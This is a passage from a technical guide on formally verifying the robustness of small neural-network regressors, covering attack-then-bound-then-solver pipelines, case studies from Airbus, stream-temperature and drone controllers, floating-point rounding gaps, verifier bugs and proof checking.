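| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for attack and solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for CROWN and solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The attack saved the most time. It ran up to 162,000 searches in about 11 seconds and found every violation, so none of the cases left for the solver had a counterexample. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

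CROWN saved only 3 seconds on the 2-epoch network, because the solver's own quick bounding already settled all but four of the surviving inputs. On the 500-epoch network, CROWN saved 260 seconds. The last 23 inputs still took 307 of the 320 seconds, about 13 seconds each, so any further savings would have to come from tighter bounds, either before the solver starts or inside it. Ducoffe and colleagues planned to pass CROWN's bounds to the solver, which had been using looser ones.

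Longer training did not make the networks more stable. The difference between 442 and 448 failures is too small to show that it made them less stable, especially with only one network for each training length. But longer training did make the networks harder to verify. CROWN proved stability for 99% of the stable inputs for the 2-epoch network and 96% for the 500-epoch one.

An input fails if any one of its 81 outputs does, so if the outputs failed independently, a failure rate of about 0.7% each would be enough to produce the overall rate of 44%. But the failures were unevenly spread. According to a later presentation on the same networks, *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), most outputs were naturally stable and about 40% were problematic. The rate for each output is therefore more useful to a designer than the overall rate. Some failures may come from the bow-tie rule itself, which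 even an accurate model can break when large loads nearly cancel.

### Bounds without an attack

Mohr and colleagues predicted the daily water temperature of six small German streams from air temperature, runoff (the flow of water in the stream) and the day of the year. For each stream, they trained networks of three sizes and used DeepPoly to bound how much the prediction could change when every air temperature could be off by about 1 °C and every runoff value by about 0.4 m³/s. In each cell of the table, the first number is the root mean square error of the predictions and the second is the computed deviation, averaged over inputs. All values are in °C.

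| Stream | 4-5-6 neurons | 9-7-13 neurons | 30-30-30 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubach | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.47 / 0.70 | 0.44 / 0.82 |
| Abens | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 1.10 | 0.50 / 1.70 |
| Bernauer Ache | 0.83 / 1.04 | 0.67 / 1.19 | 0.63 / 1.62 |
| Grosse Ohe | 0.53 / 1.18 | 0.48 / 1.07 | 0.47 / 1.18 |
| Otterbach | 1.70 / 1.45 | 1.54 / 1.36 | 1.55 / 1.44 |
| Sulzbach | 1.05 / 1.66 | 0.89 / 1.29 | 0.81 / 3.12 |

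The largest network had the smallest error for five of the six streams, so someone who looked only at the error would usually choose it. For the Sulzbach, going from the middle size to the largest cut the error by 9% but multiplied the computed deviation by 2.4. Mohr and colleagues chose the middle size as a compromise.

Part of that jump may come from DeepPoly, which gives only an upper bound. The largest network has 90 ReLU neurons and the middle one 29, and every unstable neuron adds error to the bound. If the true deviation had not risen, the bound for the large network would be at least 2.4 times too high. That is possible, but size alone cannot explain the jump, because the large networks for the other streams have the same hidden layers, and for three of them the computed deviation rose by only 0.08 to 0.12 °C. The weights of the Sulzbach network must be the cause. They could make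 the network steeper or its bounds looser.

A gradient attack on the same inputs would have helped to distinguish real instability from loose bounds. A change of 2.8 °C where DeepPoly gave 3.1 °C would have shown that the network was unstable there, whereas a largest change of 1.3 °C would have pointed to loose bounds. The researchers already had a suitable search, which they used to find the most extreme predictions for any allowed weather. It found a prediction of 61 °C for the Sulzbach, with absurd inputs, but they did not run it near the measured inputs. An exact answer was probably feasible too, since the Airbus solver handled networks with 330 neurons in seconds.

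A linear model would not have raised this doubt, because its worst-case deviation follows directly from its coefficients and is the same for every input. The Sulzbach network has eight air-temperature inputs, from two weather stations over four days. If a linear model gave these inputs non-negative coefficients that add up to at most 1, an error of 1 °C in every air temperature would change the predicted water temperature by at most 1 °C, plus whatever the runoff contributes. The middle network's 1.29 °C is close to that, and 3.12 °C is far above it.

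Linear models are not always this stable. Temperatures on consecutive days are strongly correlated, and regression on correlated inputs can produce large coefficients with opposite signs, whose absolute values add up to much more than 1. But the analyst would see this at once from the coefficients. A linear model would also have a larger prediction error, since water temperature follows air temperature along an S-shaped curve.

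In the perturbation set, an air-temperature error of 1 °C is reasonable because the weather stations are between 3 and 47 km from the streams, but the runoff error of 0.4 m³/s is harder to defend. The researchers scaled runoff from a range of −1 to 40 m³/s and then applied the same ε of 0.01 to every scaled input. The study selected streams with an average runoff of at most 1 m³/s, so the runoff error is at least 40% of the average and allows negative flow at low water. Some of the computed deviation may therefore come from impossible conditions.

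Each cell of the table also comes from only one trained network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that, for classifiers, the share of inputs proved robust can vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random training seed. Training several Sulzbach networks of each size would show whether the jump was typical or due to chance.

The group later studied the choice of inputs for 16 Bavarian streams in *Predicting stream water temperature with artificial neural networks based on open-access data* (Drainas, Kaule and colleagues, 2023). The most accurate combination of inputs differed from stream to stream, and a reasonable but random combination could more than double the error. In the earlier study, network size never changed the error by more than about a third. The inputs may therefore matter more for accuracy than the architecture,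 although each added input is another measurement that can be wrong.

### Training towards the property

Bukhari and colleagues tried to make a network robust during training. They photographed a Lego road from a small robot car and trained two networks on the 385 images to find the centre of the path. One network learned only from the data, while the other was also penalised for breaking the robustness requirement. At each training step, they used PGD to search for a slightly changed image that moved the prediction too far. They then computed the penalty with a differentiable logic, which translates a logical condition into a number that training can reduce using its gradient. In one such logic, the condition |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ becomes max(0, |f(x′) − f(x)| − δ).

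In tests, the second network, trained with the extra penalty, met the requirement far more often than the first and did better on attacked images. The paper plots the prediction errors of both networks but does not quantify the loss in accuracy.

Despite its title, *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* does not prove the requirement for either network at any ε or δ. The verifier ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds. Reluplex and another tool rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations, and nnenum stopped with an error. The only remaining result was NNV's output bounds for a single image, which covered most of the image even at ε = 0.001. The horizontal bounds were 98 pixels apart for the ordinary network and 99 for the network trained towards the property. Bounds this wide cannot prove any δ below 49 pixels, wherever the actual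 prediction lies between them. The vertical bounds were also slightly wider for the network trained towards the property. This does not show that the training failed, because the true deviation may have shrunk while the bounds stayed loose.

The network was hard to verify because all 12,544 pixels could change at once and it had about 16,000 ReLU neurons, max-pooling layers (which keep the largest value in each small patch) and a tanh at the output. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now supports both tanh and max-pooling, though accepting a network as input is much easier than finding tight bounds for it.

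*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* studies a much smaller network, a controller with six inputs and 11 hidden neurons that steers a drone shaped like a gliding seed. Thomas Flinkow, one of the robot-car researchers, also worked on this later study. The team compared an ordinary network with one trained against adversarial attacks, and used Marabou to check the requirement around each training input.

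The paper sets the tolerance to L\*/ε for a chosen constant L\*, so a larger input radius brings a stricter tolerance, whereas a Lipschitz limit would allow L\*·ε. For 10 of the 16 combinations of L\* and ε, this makes δ at least 1, which is the whole output range if the output is scaled to between 0 and 1. Both networks passed all of these for every input. The remaining six are more informative:

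| ε | δ | Ordinary network | Trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 0% |

The training helped a little. More surprisingly, reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 did not raise the pass rates at all. This may be because the published code compares the perturbed prediction with a stored training output. If that output is the target value and not the network's own prediction, many of the failures are ordinary prediction errors, which remain however small ε is.

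The timeouts are also odd, because 11 neurons have at most 2,048 activation patterns. They are probably due more to the tool setup, which involved merging two copies of the network, than to the difficulty of the problem. The paper mentions unresolved issues with the solver.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, measured how much accuracy is lost with this kind of training. They used the same drone but a larger network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The table gives the typical error as a share of the controller's output range, and the share of tests in which an attack failed to break the property. The ordinary network's error was 3.0%.

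| Property | Error after training for it | Survived attack: ordinary | Survived attack: trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 5.5% | 34% | 98% |
| Moderate output when close to the path | 8.6% | 0% | 95% |
| Pitch up when diving fast just above the path | 10.2% | 0% | 95% |
| Lipschitz limit of 0.3 near the path | 15.4% | 0% | 72% |

A different logic raised the last survival rate to 94%, with an error of 18%. The survival rates are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests only 64 test cases. They also come from attacks, so they don't prove robustness. Still, the Lipschitz limit reduced accuracy by far the most, and the simplest property reduced it the least.

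### Making sure the tools fit

The robot-car study shows why an engineer should try the verifier on an untrained network with the planned layers before collecting results from a trained one. Small design changes can make a large difference to verification. Mohr and colleagues chose ReLU because most tools required it and tanh was more accurate by less than 0.005 °C. An engineer can also remove a tanh at the output for verification. Since tanh always rises with its input, limits on the final output translate exactly into limits on the value before it.

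Tools and attacks written for classifiers are usable too. Ducoffe's presentation turns the requirement into a classification problem with three scores for an output y and its permitted limits lo and hi:

- within the limits: the smaller of y − lo and hi − y
- too low: lo − y
- too high: y − hi

The "within" score is highest whenever y lies strictly between the limits. For the example network with δ = 0.5, the limits are 1.5 and 2.5. At (1.1, 0.8) the output is 1.0 and the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The highest is the "too low" score, 0.5, so the input is a counterexample.

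α,β-CROWN is the obvious verifier to try first for the exact step, because it won the 2026 competition with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code from prompts, came close behind with 2,279.

### Order and time limits

The Airbus order works well when many inputs fail, because the attack removes them with little computation. If most inputs are likely to pass, it makes sense to start with the bounds. The solver should come last in either case. On the 2-epoch network, CROWN took only 3.3 seconds for all 1,000 inputs and proved 554 of them robust, so running it first would have avoided 554 attacks that could not succeed.

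Memory can limit a bounding method before computation time does. Faza and colleagues found that CROWN needed substantially more memory than interval propagation in the software library they used. For a wide network, it is therefore sensible to try interval bounds first and use CROWN for the inputs where they are inconclusive.

Published time limits vary a lot:

- Airbus allowed 300 seconds per input and never reached the limit.
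- *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed α,β-CROWN 45 seconds per query. On TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, 5% of the queries in the main experiment timed out, and an average of 8.6% when the researchers varied the tolerance.
- Ladner and colleagues report a run of 60,000 robustness checks on image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5% timed out, and 14% for the worst network.

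A long time limit is practical only if few inputs reach the solver. For Airbus, with a limit of 300 seconds per input, the 23 remaining inputs take at most two hours, whereas all 1,000 could take 83 hours. One solution is to run every remaining input with a short limit and then rerun only the undecided ones with a longer limit.

The results should include undecided inputs and count them as unproved. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* excluded timed-out cases from its robustness statistics, which is fair when comparing two methods on the same cases. In a safety assessment, excluding them would be misleading, because the inputs that take longest to verify are often those whose worst-case deviation is close to the tolerance.

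### What to record

For each input and output, the engineer should keep two numbers: the largest deviation that the attack found and the smallest upper bound that any method proved. The true worst case lies between them, so the record remains useful if someone later changes δ. It would also have settled much of the doubt about the Sulzbach. The rest of the record should include:

- the verdict, the method that reached it and the time it took;
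- every counterexample, with the output from an ordinary run of the network outside the verifier;
- ε and δ in physical units, together with the scaling of the inputs and outputs;
- the exact network file, its training seed, the tool versions, the time limits and the hardware;
- the prediction error on the same test inputs.

The prediction error is there because a network can become more stable by becoming less accurate, as the drone controllers did.

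### After a failed check

The counterexample is the best place to start. If it contains a negative runoff or a combination of loads that cannot occur, the perturbation set is too large. If the inputs can occur, and the physical quantity itself changes by more than δ between them, the tolerance is too strict for any accurate network. In both cases the requirement needs revision, and the new numbers should come from the sensors, the physics or the consequences of an error, because loosening δ until the network passes would make the check meaningless.

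If the requirement is sound, the architecture may be the easiest thing to change. A smaller network is usually easier to verify, and for the Sulzbach the middle-sized network was only 0.08 °C less accurate. Ducoffe suggests finding out which inputs and outputs matter and dropping the others. A designer can also use a separate network for the worst outputs, so that fixing them does not affect the outputs that already pass.

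Retraining is the remaining option. Ducoffe's presentation describes two approaches that Airbus tried after the failed checks.

**Data augmentation** adds attacked inputs to the training data. The target for an attacked input can be the true stress at the original input, which is right only if the change to the input represents a sensor error. Alternatively, the target can be the network's own prediction for the attacked input, moved to the nearest limit if it is outside the limits.

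**Certified training** puts guaranteed bounds into the training loss. Ducoffe (2025) explains in *Introducing DECOMON* that each step computes the output bounds over the perturbation set and adds a penalty if they extend beyond the permitted limits. For the example network with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, CROWN's bounds are 0.7 and 2.55 and the limits are 1.5 and 2.5. The penalty would apply to the excess of 0.8 at the bottom and 0.05 at the top. The network's true minimum is 1.0, so 0.3 of the excess at the bottom comes from the looseness of the bounds. Training therefore pushes the network to be both more stable and easier to bound.

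Airbus used certified training on separate networks for the five most problematic outputs, which lowered the failure rate by 5–10% compared with the earlier models. Ducoffe called this promising, but most of the problem remains. Some of the improvement may come from using separate networks rather than from certified training.

Training can also aim to reduce the solver's workload directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds penalties based on the interval bounds of the hidden neurons. Narrower bounds give a mixed-integer solver a tighter relaxation to start from, so this could help with leftover inputs like the 23 that took nearly all of the time for the 500-epoch network.

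Any retrained network needs the whole assessment again, including new attacks. The old counterexamples make a quick first test, but passing it proves little, because the new network may fail at different inputs. The final assessment should also include test inputs held back from earlier rounds of retraining and testing, since a network tuned repeatedly against the same 1,000 inputs may be stable mainly around those.

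## What a proved bound does not guarantee

A network can violate a requirement in use even after a verifier reports that the requirement holds. The deployed network may compute slightly different outputs from the one in the proof, the verifier may have a bug, or the proof may not cover the input that causes the violation.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network usually runs in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, single precision cannot store 16,777,217, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. *TAO* (2025), which describes a protocol for checking neural-network computations, lists reasons the order varies in practice,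 such as software that merges operations or schedules parallel work differently.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to the claims of two verifiers. Careful verifiers now round their bounds outwards, so that the bounds always contain the real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that this is not enough. A verifier that evaluates the sum above in the second order gets a range that contains only 1. That is correct for real numbers, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0. They proved that interval bounds computed in one order can miss outputs that another order produces, and that linear relaxation and zonotopes have the same weakness.

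To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons react to the machine's numerical precision or order of operations and then change the predicted label. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% on some machines and 0.11% on others. One version failed when a GPU processed one image at a time but worked when the same GPU processed ten at a time. They then ran eight verifiers on the modified networks.

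| What the network reacts to | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|
| Precision | all eight |
| Order of operations, easiest version | none |
| Order of operations, harder version | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of operations, hardest version | all eight |

The other four verifiers (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) probably caught the harder version by luck, because their bounds were wider or they summed in a different order. The hardest version is a strict test. None of the environments the researchers tried triggered it, but they counted it because some possible order of summation would.

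They recommend running the network in a deterministic environment and computing bounds that follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding. They do not provide a tool that does this. Making a large network reproducible slows it down, but a regressor with a few hundred neurons can run on a single processor thread with little loss of speed.

Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Existing tools are not ready for this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), eight software verifiers attempted 912 problems, and none proved more than 76 properties. The best configuration of one tool, CBMC, gave 375 correct verdicts and 69 wrong ones.

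Rounding also affects counterexamples. In VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they added a second set of scores that accepted near misses of up to 10⁻⁶. Five of the seven tools had more incorrect results under these scores. A proof overturned by a near miss may still be correct in exact arithmetic.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample with the same version of the software on a CPU. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but that the verdicts still depend on the machine because the reference calculation also rounds.

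### A safety margin for rounding

An engineer can avoid most of these disputes by proving a slightly stricter tolerance than necessary. Let f be the network over real numbers and f̂ the deployed one, and suppose rounding changes any output in the perturbation set by at most E. Then

|f̂(x′) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + 2E.

A proof that f meets the tolerance δ − 2E therefore guarantees that f̂ meets δ. E is counted twice because both predictions are rounded. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the same argument for classifiers.

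Murray calculates the rounding error layer by layer. When a neuron adds up n products of weights and inputs, the error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|),

plus a negligible term for extremely small numbers, provided that no value is too large to store. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The formula holds for every order of addition, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one the machine uses. Each later layer can amplify the error it receives and adds its own.

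For a neuron with 216 inputs, as in the first layer of the Airbus networks, the first factor is about 0.000013. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, rounding changes the sum by at most 0.00013. In half precision (16 bits), u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit rises to 1.1, which could use up the whole tolerance.

For the small example network in single precision, E is below 10⁻⁶ on the square of radius 0.2 around (0.9, 1.0). The worst-case deviation there is 1.0, so a tolerance of δ = 1.01 leaves a margin of 0.01, which is much larger than E. With δ = 1.0 the margin is zero, so the proof for real numbers does not carry over to the deployed network.

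A margin also fails when a network adds and subtracts huge numbers. Murray added a million to every neuron in a classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the network loses small differences. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. An attack found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates, and to up to 7.9% of the certificates for similar networks on other datasets. The same attack found none for the original networks.

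Rounding is therefore a minor risk for an ordinary single-precision regressor with sensibly scaled inputs. It matters more if the network file comes from someone the engineer does not trust, or if an input is badly scaled. For example, the current date in seconds since 1970 is about 1.8 billion, and single-precision numbers of that size are 128 apart. Running the same inputs on the target machine and in double precision is a quick check that reveals a problem if the outputs differ greatly, but a small difference does not rule one out.

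Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a pure Lipschitz limit can fail whatever the margin on δ. The limit also needs a small constant allowance.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong results if its code has bugs. These bugs are hard to notice when the verifier reports a proof of a property that no other tool can settle, because nobody knows the right answer. In VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of image-classifier problems, and the organisers later found these results unsound.

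Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems with known answers. They trained 26 small classifiers to mislabel chosen points by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that a gradient attack with 1,000 starts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports a problem with one of these counterexamples as proved must have a bug. The original set also contains ordinary problems, so that developers cannot assume every property is false, but every problem in the version used in VNN-COMP 2025 has a counterexample.

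The tests exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two failed on the same networks, which had average-pooling layers (these replace each small patch of values with its average). Both tools relied on auto_LiRPA, a library that wrongly treated the step from one patch to the next as always equal to the patch size. Its developers have since fixed this. Two verifiers that share a library can make the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown.

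New code keeps introducing errors. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such results, NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one.

These benchmarks mostly use classifiers, but an engineer can easily make a similar test for a regressor. A gradient attack on the example network finds a deviation of 1.0, so the requirement with δ = 0.99 is false. The engineer can give this query to the verifier with its built-in attack turned off, so that it must use its bounding code. If it reports that the requirement holds, there is a bug in the verifier or a mistake in the query. The engineer can also run the network on random permitted inputs and check that every output lies within the computed bounds, apart from rounding. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, does this second check automatically.

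### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a "holds" verdict alone comes with no evidence, so some verifiers also output a proof. A proof that the example network never exceeds 2.5 on the square could consist of the split at x₁ = x₂ and the multiplier β = 4 from the section on exact answers.

Finding the right split and multiplier may take a long search, but to check the proof, a program only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole square and that the arithmetic is right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains that a verifier is usually too complex to prove correct, but a checker can be simple enough. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural-network proofs that is itself proved correct.

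Few verifiers can produce proofs, and most of those use their own formats. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a logic solver to produce proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent program can check. The proofs were valid in the vast majority of cases. Proof size is another obstacle, because verifiers store many intermediate facts that later steps might use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the facts that the final proof does not use. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organisers want to eventually.

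A checked proof rules out errors in the search, but the checker does not test whether the query expresses the intended property. If the user forgot to negate the requirement or entered the wrong ε, the proof can be valid without establishing that property.

### Inputs between the tested points

A local proof covers only the perturbation set around one input point. For a regressor with four input variables scaled to between 0 and 1, and an ε of 0.01, each perturbation set is a box with sides of 0.02 and a volume of 0.00000016. Proofs at 1,000 test points therefore cover at most 0.016% of the input space. Real inputs occupy only part of that space, but most new readings will still fall outside the boxes.

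If the test points are a random sample of the inputs the regressor will receive and all 1,000 pass, the 3/N rule for random draws also applies. We can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of future inputs would fail, as long as conditions stay the same.

Another option is to check each new input during operation. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, considered this too slow for most systems. It is more realistic for a small regressor, since CROWN took about 3 milliseconds per input on one of the Airbus networks. But it cannot help if engineers need a guarantee before the system goes into service.

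Global robustness, which limits the deviation for every pair of inputs within ε of each other, provides that guarantee. It is harder to prove because neither input is fixed. An exact solver has to model two copies of the network, so a network with 64 neurons can require 128 on/off choices. Because the domain is large, most neurons can be on for some inputs and off for others. Wang and colleagues measured the computation required for regressors that predict a car's fuel consumption, with each input allowed to change by up to 0.001.

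| Hidden neurons | Exact deviation | Proved upper bound | Time for exact answer | Time for bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.8 s | 1 s |
| 32 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 74 s | 5 s |
| 64 | at least 0.045 | 0.073 | over 24 hours | 50 s |

For local robustness, by contrast, the Airbus solver handled networks with 330 neurons in seconds per input.

The faster method tracks the difference between the two copies at every neuron. If two inputs to a ReLU differ by some amount, its outputs differ by no more than that, and in the same direction. In the example network, with both inputs between 0 and 2 and ε = 0.2, the output ranges from −4 to 4, so bounding the two copies separately gives an upper bound of 8 on their difference. Tracking the difference reduces this bound to 1.6, and the true maximum is 1.2. More recently, *Branch and Bound for Relational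 Verification of Neural Networks* applied case splitting to the same problem.

### Errors outside the perturbation set

A thermometer that drifts by 0.1 °C a month exceeds an error limit of 0.5 °C after five months, and from then on the proof no longer applies. The proof also stops applying if a sensor gets stuck, someone swaps two cables or a software update changes a unit. The verifier cannot detect these problems, so regular calibration and checks for implausible readings have to catch them.

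A proved bound may not cover errors that move together, because the perturbation set may exclude them. An L∞ ball includes them, but other sets may not. With 100 sensors and an L2 ball of radius 0.2, a fault that shifts every reading by the same amount is outside the ball once the shift exceeds 0.02.

### Stable but wrong

A constant model passes every local or global robustness requirement that compares its predictions only with each other. For the power plant in the first section, a model that always predicts 458 MW meets all such requirements but is wrong by up to 38 MW. A regressor that isn't constant can also be wrong by 10 MW at some input and by the same amount throughout the perturbation set.

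A safety argument therefore also needs a limit on the prediction error. Wang and colleagues combined the two limits for a simulated car that uses a camera to estimate its distance from the car in front. They proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's largest error on the original images was 0.0730, so they put the total error at no more than 0.1298, which is within the controller's safe limit of 0.14.

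Only the 0.0568 bound is proved. The larger number is the worst error in a dataset, and the error on a new image could exceed it. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with perturbed images, the total error stayed below 0.14. But with pixel changes of up to 10/255, five times the assumed limit, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Differences between training seeds

A proof applies to one set of weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* measured how much the results change when a developer retrains the same design with a different random seed. The researchers trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits and ten that detect frost in images of Mars, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 inputs for each. Across the digit classifiers, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while the share of inputs proved robust at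 ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the frost classifiers, the largest standard deviation in that share was 11.8 points.

Part of this spread comes from counting passes and failures. The average share for digits fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a modest difference in how much change each network tolerates can move the share by tens of points. The study tested classifiers, and the effect may be larger or smaller for regressors. Comparing a regressor's worst-case deviation across seeds would show the differences more directly than a pass rate, because it measures how far the output can move instead of only whether it stays within a limit.

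Choosing the seed with the best result doesn't always yield a network that does well on other inputs. When the 100 inputs were split into two halves, the correlation between the networks' results on each half was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for frost, so a network that did well on one half was often not among the best on the other. The proofs for each network remain valid, but they are poor evidence about other inputs or a retrained version.

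### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The exact query in physical units, and the verifier's answer to a version that is known to be false.
- A comparison between the deployed network's outputs on the target machine and a double-precision run, with the margin left in δ for rounding.
- For the most important "holds" verdicts, a checked proof or a second verifier that does not share the first one's bounding library.
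- How the engineer chose the test points, and what the system does with inputs far from all of them.
- A list of plausible sensor faults outside the perturbation set, and what would detect each one.
- The largest prediction errors on held-out data, next to those of a constant model.
- Results for several training seeds, if the claim is about a design and not a single network file.
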